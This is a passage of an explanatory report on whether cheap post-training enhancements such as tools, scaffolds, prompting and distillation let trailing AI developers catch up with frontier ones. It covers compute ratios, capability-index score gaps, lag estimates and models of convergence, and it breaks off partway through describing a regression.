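# Whether cheap enhancements narrow or preserve the gap between frontier and trailing AI developers

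## Frontier and trailing developers, cheap enhancements, and three ways to measure a gap

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI models, at a cost few others could afford. Many more developers have less money and fewer chips, and their best models are weaker. Anyone with sufficient access to a trained model can often improve it considerably for a small fraction of its original training cost. They can connect it to a search engine, train it briefly on well-chosen examples, or write software that lets it work through a long task in steps. Researchers disagree about whether these cheap enhancements narrow the gap between the two groups. Some expect them to let the poorer developers catch up, while others expect the richer ones to apply the same techniques to better models and stay as far ahead as before.

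A *frontier developer* is one whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. A *trailing developer* is one whose best model is clearly behind that level, usually because it has less computing power, or *compute*. A company can move from one category to the other over time.

### How developers make a model and then improve it

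A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called *weights* that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

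The result is a *base model*, and the work that follows is cheaper. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on a much smaller and more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, as judged by people or, in subjects like mathematics and programming, by an automatic check. Engineers then build a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The finished model also uses compute each time it answers a question, and a developer can get better answers by using more compute at this stage to let the model write out intermediate reasoning first. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from these later stages, which is part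 of why the dispute about them matters.

An *enhancement* is any technique applied after pre-training that raises performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted enhancements into five kinds:

- Tools. A model that is unreliable at arithmetic can pass the sum to a calculator, and one that lacks recent facts can look them up in a web browser. The developer usually has to fine-tune the model to use the tool well.
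- Prompting. The user changes only the text that goes in, for instance by asking the model to think "step by step" or by putting a few solved problems ahead of the new one.
- Scaffolding. A *scaffold*, also called a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for working through a task. A coding assistant that splits a job into parts, writes some code, runs it, feeds the error message back to the model and tries again is a model inside a scaffold.
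- Solution choice. The model produces many answers to one mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picks the one to submit.
- Data. The developer fine-tunes on better examples, such as a carefully cleaned set of scientific texts. The examples can also come from another model: *distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

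The kinds of enhancement overlap in practice, since a coding assistant of this sort uses both tools and a scaffold and may also choose among several attempts.

Enhancements can require extra compute once, during training, or each time the model is used. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. Step-by-step prompting needs no extra training, but it can multiply the compute needed to produce an answer by about ten, and generating a hundred candidate solutions takes even more. Davidson and colleagues' estimates leave out human labour. To compare techniques that help on very different tests, they converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. This was above five for most of the techniques they studied.

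### Who the trailing developers are

Many of the best-known trailing developers are Chinese. On the capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have followed some months behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor" and reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

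The group also includes developers outside China, such as Mistral AI in France and small firms like Arcee AI, an American start-up whose 400-billion-weight model, Trinity Large, is covered in Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). It includes non-companies too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A university group can skip pre-training by downloading a base model that somebody else paid for and working only on enhancements, but its position then depends heavily on which base models it can get.

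### Open-weight models as a stand-in

Most attempts to measure the gap do not compare companies directly. They compare *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and run, with *closed models*, which people can reach only through the developer's own services. (Open-weight is a looser term than open source, because the developer often keeps the training data and code private.)

There are good practical reasons for this. Outsiders can test open-weight models freely, and the release dates are public. The two populations also overlap a great deal. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026, the top four models on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open. An open-weight model is also available to every other trailing developer with the hardware to run it, so the best one roughly sets the minimum capability available to the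 whole group.

Using open-weight models to represent trailing developers can make the gap look too large or too small. Some trailing developers keep their strongest models closed. Epoch AI points out that Alibaba has released most of its models openly since mid-2024 but held back the best. When the best trailing model is closed, comparing only open-weight models makes trailing developers seem further behind than they are.

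The opposite error arises when a frontier developer publishes weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and Google DeepMind did in April 2026 with Gemma 4. Such a release could raise the best open-weight score even though no trailing developer had become better at training models. OpenAI's release did not raise that score. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141, below the 146 of an open model that Alibaba had released in July and well below the 150 of GPT-5, the closed model that OpenAI released two days later.

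Developers also change their minds about whether to release their models openly. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model openly, while Meta, long a champion of open weights, has recently moved the other way. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) attributes such choices to strategy as well as ideals; Mistral, for example, presents open weights as serving France's aim of sovereignty in AI. A change in the measured gap between open and closed models may therefore reflect a change in who publishes weights, even if no developer's ability to build models has changed.

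### The ratio, the score gap and the lag

"How far behind?" has at least three answers, in different units.

One way to measure the gap is as a ratio of resources, *R*, which is the frontier developer's effective compute divided by the trailing developer's. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If a developer's methods need only a fifth of the compute that standard methods need for the same result, its effective compute is five times its training compute. An enhancement multiplies effective compute by roughly its compute-equivalent gain. If it multiplies both developers' effective compute by five, *R* doesn't change. *R* falls only if the trailing developer gets the larger multiple, and much of the disagreement about enhancements is about whether that happens.

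*R* is also the hardest of the three to observe, because developers often do not disclose their training compute. Distillation makes *R* harder to interpret, too. Epoch AI explains in an essay on software progress that a distilled model needs little compute of its own because it draws on an existing larger model. This saving helps a developer match capabilities that someone has already reached, but not exceed them.

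The *score gap* is the difference between the best frontier score and the best trailing score on the same date. It is easy to observe but depends on the test. On a test marked out of 100, the gap has to shrink once the leader nears full marks, whatever happens to the underlying abilities. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is meant to reduce this problem by fitting a single capability score to a model's results on many benchmark tests. In Epoch AI's simplified picture, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each doubling of effective compute then adds the same number of points, and a constant *R* produces a constant score gap.

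The *lag* is the time between a frontier model reaching a capability level and a trailing model reaching it. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which reached the same level 4.3 months later. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), defines the lag exactly, as the open model's release date minus the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. Using a similar approach, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind in December 2026. This kind of lag can be measured only after a trailing model has reached the level, so nobody can yet know the lag for the newest frontier model.

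The ratio and the lag are connected. Suppose effective compute grows exponentially on both sides at the same rate *g*. After a time *t*, the trailing developer's effective compute has grown by a factor of e^(*gt*). It reaches the frontier developer's starting level when that factor equals *R*, which gives

lag = ln(*R*) / *g*

As a hypothetical example, if the ratio *R* is 10 and both developers' effective compute grows tenfold a year, then *g* is ln(10), or about 2.3 per year. The lag is exactly 12 months, because the trailing developer's effective compute takes one year to grow tenfold.

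A shorter lag is ambiguous because it can occur without the trailing developer gaining any relative ground. If an enhancement favoured the trailing developer enough to cut *R* from ten to five, the lag would drop to about 8.4 months. If *R* instead stayed at ten and growth on both sides sped up to a hundredfold a year, the lag would drop further, to six months. But the trailing developer would still have a tenth of the leader's effective compute and, on the straight-line picture, the same score gap.

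The conversion also depends heavily on *g*, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI's best guess for the part of the growth that comes from better methods and data is about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. If *R* is ten, the lag would be about 40 months with total growth of twofold a year and about seven months with fiftyfold growth. If the frontier developer's effective compute grows faster than the trailing developer's, both *R* and the lag increase every year.

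### The relative gap and the absolute threshold

Cheap enhancements raise two questions about trailing developers. The first is whether enhancements narrow the relative gap by making *R* smaller, so that trailing developers end up closer to the frontier than their compute alone would put them. The second is when trailing developers will cross an *absolute threshold*, regardless of who is ahead at the time. An absolute threshold is a fixed capability level that matters in itself, such as the level at which a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. The relative gap matters most to someone worried about commercial or military advantage, while the threshold matters more to someone worried about misuse.

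The answers can differ, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) offer a simple model of why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They treat performance as a function of the money a developer invests in training compute, and ask what happens when better hardware and methods make each dollar buy more. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*). A given budget also buys higher performance, which benefits all developers, including the richest (the *performance effect*). If everyone has equal access to the improvements, capabilities spread to poorer developers, while the richest keep their lead and still reach new capabilities first. Their model is about the cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to enhancements.

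If an enhancement multiplied effective compute by five for both developers at the same time in the illustrative case above, the ratio would remain ten and the lag would remain 12 months, but both developers would reach any fixed level about 8.4 months sooner. Conversely, if frontier progress stalled below the threshold, trailing developers could close the gap completely without crossing the threshold.

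## The case that enhancements let trailing developers catch up

The case that trailing developers can catch up rests on enhancements costing far less than pre-training. A frontier developer's main advantage is that it can pay for a very large pre-training run. If an enhancement improves a weaker base model as much as several times more pre-training would, at a hundredth of the cost, a developer that cannot afford the large run can still get much of its benefit. Epoch AI describes compute-poor companies as having about a tenth of the frontier's compute. Davidson and colleagues, summarising their 2023 review of enhancements, say the typical gain is equivalent to between five and thirty times more training compute on the tests where a technique is relevant. If those figures carried over to general ability, one or two good techniques would close the tenfold gap.

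### Converting a better score into compute

The argument depends on the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues define in four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *q* of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that an unenhanced model would need to reach *q*.
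4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

In a hypothetical example, a model trained with 10^23 arithmetic operations scores 40% on a test without the enhancement and 50% with it. If an unenhanced model would need 5 × 10^23 operations to score 50%, the gain is a factor of five. This definition assumes that every training run uses its compute as well as possible. If a developer trained the larger model wastefully, a small model beats it easily and the gain is overestimated.

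Davidson and colleagues used results from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases in which a small enhanced model outscored a larger model without the enhancement, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. This ratio is a lower bound on the gain, because the small model did more than match the larger one. Many of the gains were more than 20-fold.

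In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights generated 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second model picked the most promising. Together they beat a 175-billion-weight version that had only been fine-tuned on the same problems, for a gain of more than 26. In another case, GPT-3.5 used a scaffold to test its code and search through alternatives. It outperformed GPT-4 without a scaffold on a programming test, although GPT-4 had probably taken ten times as much compute to train.

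The first method multiplied the compute per answer by about 200 and the second by about 80. The added expense matters a great deal to a company with millions of users, but much less to someone who wants the answer to one difficult question, since a single answer normally costs very little.

Davidson and colleagues inferred from these prices that a wider range of people could advance AI capabilities. They put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, which few organisations could pay. Fine-tuning at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and some techniques needed less than 0.01%, or under $5,000. They worried that rules aimed at large training runs would not cover any of this work. They did not predict that trailing developers would catch up. The catch-up view also assumes that cheap gains most help the developers who could not afford the expensive ones.

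### Toolformer against GPT-3

Toolformer illustrates such a gain. Its developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Training the base model took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, and the fine-tuning added about 10^19, or roughly 0.1%. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, some 20 times as many as the base model. Toolformer still outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so Davidson and colleagues credit the tools with a gain on those tests equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

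The gain was much smaller on other tasks. On another set of question-answering tests, Davidson and colleagues could compare Toolformer with OPT, a 66-billion-weight model trained with about seven times as much compute. The tools did not significantly improve translation, even though one of them was a translator. GPT-3 had no tools in these tests, and it differed from Toolformer in more than size. The result supports the claim that on a particular task, arithmetic, a developer with a small model could outdo a much richer developer's model without tools for almost nothing.

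Other gains in the review are smaller than they first appear. Davidson and colleagues initially estimated that step-by-step prompting gave a more than ninefold gain on many tests, using Google's PaLM models. Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, which made it easier to beat. When they repeated the estimate with newer models and less mathematical tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation didn't work. Researchers also tend to publish the tests that make their own techniques look good. And combining two techniques that each give a fivefold gain on the same task probably gives less than a 25-fold gain, though Davidson and colleagues had too little data to estimate how much less.

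Later estimates have not settled on a lower figure. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that the older GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times more pre-training compute to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions and two mathematics tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on rapid AI progress, mentions a threefold gain every year from enhancements but calls the figure "purported". Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the organisation SaferAI, tried to work out such a trend from the 2023 review and concluded that the data were insufficient. A single technique can clearly produce a large gain on a test that suits it, but how fast such gains accumulate is much less certain.

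### Diminishing returns and the "meek" developer

A second argument for catch-up applies even if enhancements favour no one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that extra compute eventually improves models so little that a developer on a small fixed budget can build models, which they call "meek", that perform almost as well as those of a developer whose budget grows exponentially.

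They measure performance by *loss*, which is the average error a language model makes when it predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. Loss falls with effective training compute *C* along a curve that other researchers fitted to earlier training runs:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute shrinks only the first term, which could be called the avoidable loss, so the total loss cannot fall below 1.7.

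Two developers start level, with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 operations. Every year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation go 2.8 times as far. The meek developer keeps spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also spends 3.6 times more every year, and its effective compute grows about 14-fold. The equation then gives the following results:

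| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Meek developer's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years and then narrows, even though the leader's budget advantage keeps growing. By year ten, the leader has almost no avoidable loss left to remove, while the trailing developer is still reducing its own. The timing depends on the assumptions. With an older, flatter scaling curve, Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap peaks after about ten years, but the two developers still converge afterward.

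In this model, a trailing developer can gain ground even while *R*, the ratio of effective compute, gets worse every year. The algorithmic figure of 2.8 comes from studies of pre-training, but an enhancement available to everyone would enter the equation in the same way. Multiplying both developers' effective compute by five would leave *R* unchanged but reduce both avoidable losses, and the gap between them, by about 22%. In Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, Jayson Lynch, who co-wrote the paper, concludes that companies that fine-tune models for particular uses, or bring good data of their own, will be better placed than companies that build ever-larger systems.

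People who only want to run a model could catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price, adjusted for efficiency, grows ninefold a year. A model ten times larger corresponds to about a hundred times more training compute, so even a small annual saving in running costs lets users run models trained with much more compute. The process stops when the user can afford to run the best available model.

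They acknowledge that their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models in one low price band, the best score rapidly approached the best score overall. But when they compared models with a similar number of weights, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. On one knowledge test, the gap was also largest in 2023 and 2024, whereas their training model predicted that it would peak around 2027 for models of that size.

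### Objections to the convergence argument

The most serious objection comes from the same MIT group. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the prediction depends on how one measures performance. Suppose a task consists of many steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets 99% of steps right can finish a task of about 69 steps half the time, while one that gets 99.9% right can finish a task of about 693 steps equally often. Their accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point, but the second model can handle tasks ten times as long.

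Either measure might be the right one. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in between. For this engineer, the better model's advantage fades as both models approach 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can reliably complete, and will keep benefiting from larger models.

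The paper generalizes this. Any measure with an upper limit eventually converges if the poorer developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. A measure without a limit converges only if it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given reasonably regular growth). This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising in base ten from 1.3 to 1.6 as compute goes from 10^20 to 10^40.

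The Epoch Capabilities Index rises faster than that, because in Epoch AI's simplified picture it follows the logarithm of compute. Under the meek model's assumptions, the leader's relative advantage in compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The gap in loss between the two developers' models would then shrink towards zero, while the gap between the same models on the index would widen by the same number of points every year.

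The catch-up view is therefore most convincing for work where extra capability stops being useful past some level. In chess, for example, engines can keep improving as compute grows, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can already defeat a world champion, and someone who wants to beat human players gains nothing from a stronger engine. Some programming may be approaching a similar point. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* cites many reports that recent open-weight models, running in a good scaffold on modest consumer hardware, are nearly as useful as coding assistants as the closed frontier models of late 2025.

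The model also assumes that every developer benefits from better algorithms. But a frontier company may keep its best methods secret, or develop methods that work only with its own hardware and scaffolds. Fogelson and colleagues argue that secrecy would slow convergence but not prevent it, as long as some progress remains shared. Even so, the leader's advantage may grow for years before it starts to shrink. Some algorithms also help more at larger scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as changing with training compute. This scale effect would favour the leader.

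Gundlach and colleagues are themselves unsure whether their results hold for models trained with reinforcement learning or artificially generated data. Their curve describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and these methods can teach a model things that are not in that text. This matters particularly for enhancements because much of the recent improvement after pre-training has come from these methods. They also note that a tiny difference in overall loss can hide a large difference in ability. Very little text consists of arithmetic, for instance, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that small part well.

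### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of OpenAI's GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later, on 27 January 2026. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, with uncertainty ranges that mostly overlap (146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5 and 145.1 to 154.6 for Kimi K2.5). Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. Similarly, a year earlier, DeepSeek trained R1 with roughly a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI tentatively attributes to o1.

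The comparison supports the claim that a trailing developer can do a great deal with less compute, but it cannot show that enhancements made the difference. Nobody has published scores for the two base models on the same index before any enhancement, so it is unclear how much of Moonshot's progress came from pre-training and how much came afterwards. Better pre-training is a plausible explanation. Moonshot also seems to have used nearly 40% more training compute for Kimi K2.5 than for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning of the kind that Davidson and colleagues studied typically adds less than 1% to training compute. Distillation may also have contributed, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

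GPT-5 also relied on enhancements, so it isn't an unenhanced baseline. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5's training compute is therefore weak evidence of how large a training run OpenAI could have carried out.

The choice of frontier model also affects the result. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, has a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations, about 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5, and a slightly lower score of 147.4. This comparison makes Moonshot look remarkably efficient, but xAI may have used its compute badly. The result also depends on when the models are compared. By the end of January 2026, the best OpenAI model on the index was GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, which put Kimi K2.5 six points behind.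 When GPT-5 came out, the best open-weight model had been about four points behind. Moonshot had nearly reached OpenAI's level of the previous summer, but the score gap between models available at the same time had not narrowed.

Larger datasets point to the same rapid fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. Its overall estimate is a sixtyfold fall every year, or a halving about every two months. A commenter on the forum version thought this too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and partly because test questions leak into training data. The estimate also combines gains from better pre-training with gains from everything done after it.

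Comparing many models that started from similar amounts of pre-training would isolate the effect of enhancements. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for about 7,000 open-weight models and, for each level of pre-training compute, estimated the score that only 2% of fine-tuned or otherwise post-trained models exceed. This is roughly the best result a developer could expect from a base model with that much pre-training compute, using current techniques.

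On difficult mathematics and on following instructions, base models scored well below this ceiling, so later training could improve them a lot. On a broad knowledge test, they were already close to it. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the ceiling fitted to one period still held for models released in the next. It did on four of their six tests, to within two percentage points of the intended coverage, but in mathematics it kept rising. If new enhancements were steadily replacing pre-training compute in general, the ceiling should have risen on most of the tests. The study does not measure gains from tools and scaffolds, which could be larger. Its results suggest that post-training can help a trailing developer catch up a lot in mathematics but much less in general knowledge.

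### Faster cycles of improvement

Even if enhancements do not replace much compute, they could shorten the lag by making advances quicker to copy. Shayne Longpre, a PhD candidate at MIT who studies AI policy, makes this case in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. He thinks the frontier companies' protection against competitors is shrinking, and cites Epoch AI research that puts the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at about three to six months. The article's explanation is that so much progress now comes after the initial training. Companies can improve a model without building a new base model by applying more reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, giving it more time to reason, or letting it take in more text at once. They can release improved versions every week or two, "like patches to regular software".

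A trailing developer could respond to an advance in weeks if it can add the same improvement to a base model it already has. If it has to start a new pre-training run, the run alone may take three months, by Epoch AI's illustrative figure, while the leader moves further ahead.

The article's own example is less encouraging for trailing developers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and within a week the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, which many people on social media called a cut-price alternative. But GLM-5 did not come close to Opus 4.6. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scores 155.3 and GLM-5 scores 146.6, less than a point above the open-weight model that Alibaba had released the previous July. Longpre does not expect the gap to disappear, predicting that cheap models that people run themselves will handle more and more everyday tasks but that users will still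 turn to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for important skilled work.

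## The case that frontier developers keep their lead by using the same enhancements

A technique that is cheap for a trailing developer takes up an even smaller share of a frontier developer's budget. If Moonshot can improve a model for under 1% of the cost of training it, OpenAI can do the same to a stronger model and have far more money left to look for the next technique. Many results that are encouraging for trailing developers compare an enhanced small model with a large model that lacks the enhancement. Toolformer beat GPT-3 at arithmetic when only Toolformer had a calculator, but a frontier developer can give its own models a calculator too.

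Frontier developers rely heavily on enhancements. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) covers internal figures that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index Anthropic builds from various capability tests. Nearly all of the ten-point gain seems to have come from later training, chiefly reinforcement learning.

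### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues give this view its clearest theoretical form, in a model that treats training as two conversions. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy *f*ₕ(*i*) operations of compute at current hardware prices. Its algorithms then turn the compute into performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up and to the left. The leftward movement is the access effect, in which reaching a given level of performance requires less investment. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The upward movement is the performance effect, in which the same investment yields better performance.

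Suppose that a model with some new ability would cost $1 billion to train today, and that the cost falls tenfold every year. A frontier company with a fixed budget of $100 million can train the model after one year, a smaller company with $10 million after two, and a research group with $1 million after three. By then, however, the frontier company's $100 million buys a model that would cost $100 billion today.

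The richest developer always leads in this model because every developer's spending translates into capability along the same upward-sloping curve. The size of the lead depends on the curve's shape, and Pilz and colleagues make no empirical claim about that shape. Their model shows that a lead can persist as costs fall, but it cannot show how large today's leads are or whether they will last.

The argument also assumes, for simplicity, that each developer's budget stays constant, that everyone has equal access to better hardware and methods, and that each developer can use only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Budgets have grown fastest among leading developers. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Access to methods is also unequal, since OpenAI published the architecture,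 data and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost none of this for GPT-4. Relaxing the first two assumptions therefore favours the leader, but relaxing the third helps trailing developers, who can download base models such as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

The leader's advantage shrinks when performance can barely improve further or when, as with chess engines, further improvement stops being useful. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves little room for improvement. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so poorer developers can catch up. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect, as in Gundlach and colleagues' argument about "meek" models. Even so, a leader might keep its customers because switching is inconvenient, or because a tiny advantage is worth a lot, as in high-speed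 trading.

### When an enhancement narrows the gap

For enhancements, the assumption of equal access matters most. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that the key condition for an efficiency gain to narrow the gap is that it helps compute-poor companies much more than compute-rich ones.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year for both developers, a leader with *R* times its rival's effective compute is 12 × log₁₀(*R*) months ahead. The hypothetical leader with ten times its rival's effective compute is therefore 12 months ahead.

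| Who gains | Ratio *R* | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 12 months |
| Both developers, fivefold | 10 | 12 months |
| Trailing developer alone, fivefold | 2 | 3.6 months |
| Leader alone, fivefold | 50 | 20.4 months |
| Both, but the trailing developer gains a lasting extra threefold | 3.3 | 6.3 months |

The 3.6-month gain in the third row lasts only until the leader adopts the enhancement too. The lasting threefold advantage in the last row removes almost half the lag, but removing all of it would take a lasting tenfold advantage. Faster growth by the leader can also offset an advantage. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year and the trailing developer's only eightfold, a threefold advantage would be gone in about five years.

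The table shows lags after the effects of a one-off jump have passed. Just after both developers adopt a fivefold enhancement, the measured lag also drops to 3.6 months, because the trailing developer jumps past levels that the leader had climbed through gradually. The lag stays at 3.6 months for 3.6 months, then rises, returning to 12 months a year after adoption. *R* stays the same throughout, and on the straight-line picture so does the score gap. A shorter lag soon after a powerful technique spreads is therefore weak evidence that trailing developers are catching up.

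Reasoning models may be a case of one developer gaining an advantage that a rival later matched. The forum writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that frontier progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that the speed-up was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling only in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects came from the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Others credit AI agents that help write Anthropic's code, and the data are too sparse to settle which explanation is right. If nostalgebraist is right, a technique that roughly doubled the rate of progress gave OpenAI an advantage over another frontier developer for only about a year.

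Ho considers three ways in which compute-poor companies might gain more than their rivals. They could invent better methods faster, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first could take a trailing developer past the leader. Ho doubts that copying favours them much, and guesses that training on outputs shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

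### Who invents the next method

A shortage of chips can encourage invention. DeepSeek developed a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, and a network design that needs less memory. Ho notes that a company with small training runs can also take more risks on unproven ideas, because it loses less when one fails.

Ho still thinks the leaders will probably innovate faster. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so those with more compute can test more ideas, and at larger scales. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI also produced many of the most important advances so far, including modern language models and reasoning models.

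Tadepalli puts rough numbers on the value of research compute in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). In one model that Tadepalli uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A leader with equally good staff and ten times a rival's research compute would improve its methods about 2.8 times as fast. The model's exponents are assumptions, and some of the leader's discoveries would reach its rivals. But if the model is even roughly right, a company's lead in algorithms comes partly from the extra compute it used earlier.

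Some methods also give larger gains to developers with more compute. The clearest known case is the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the switch was equivalent to about a sixfold increase in compute for models trained with 10^15 operations, and a 28-fold increase at 10^17. The gain slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. If that pattern held in the hypothetical case above, *R* would rise from 10 to about 22 and the lag to 16 months, even if both developers switched on the same day. But the Transformer is an extreme example. Most of the other innovations tested in the same experiments gave small gains that did not depend on scale. The Transformer is also a change to pre-training, so it is weak evidence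 about whether enhancements behave the same way.

Leaders can delay the spread of their discoveries by keeping them secret. The evaluation organisation METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that its rivals lack some of its methods and would benefit from them, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

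### Measuring how much of the lead comes from compute

If frontier developers owe their position mainly to compute, better methods alone will not bring a trailing developer level with them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the contribution of each. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated each model's training compute from its number of weights and the amount of text it learned from. Then they fitted this equation:

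ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*c*) + period + developer + remainder

Here *y* is the score, corrected for guessing, and *c* is training compute. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the score, a scale on which moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than from 50% to 55%. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures what one company does better than others with the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

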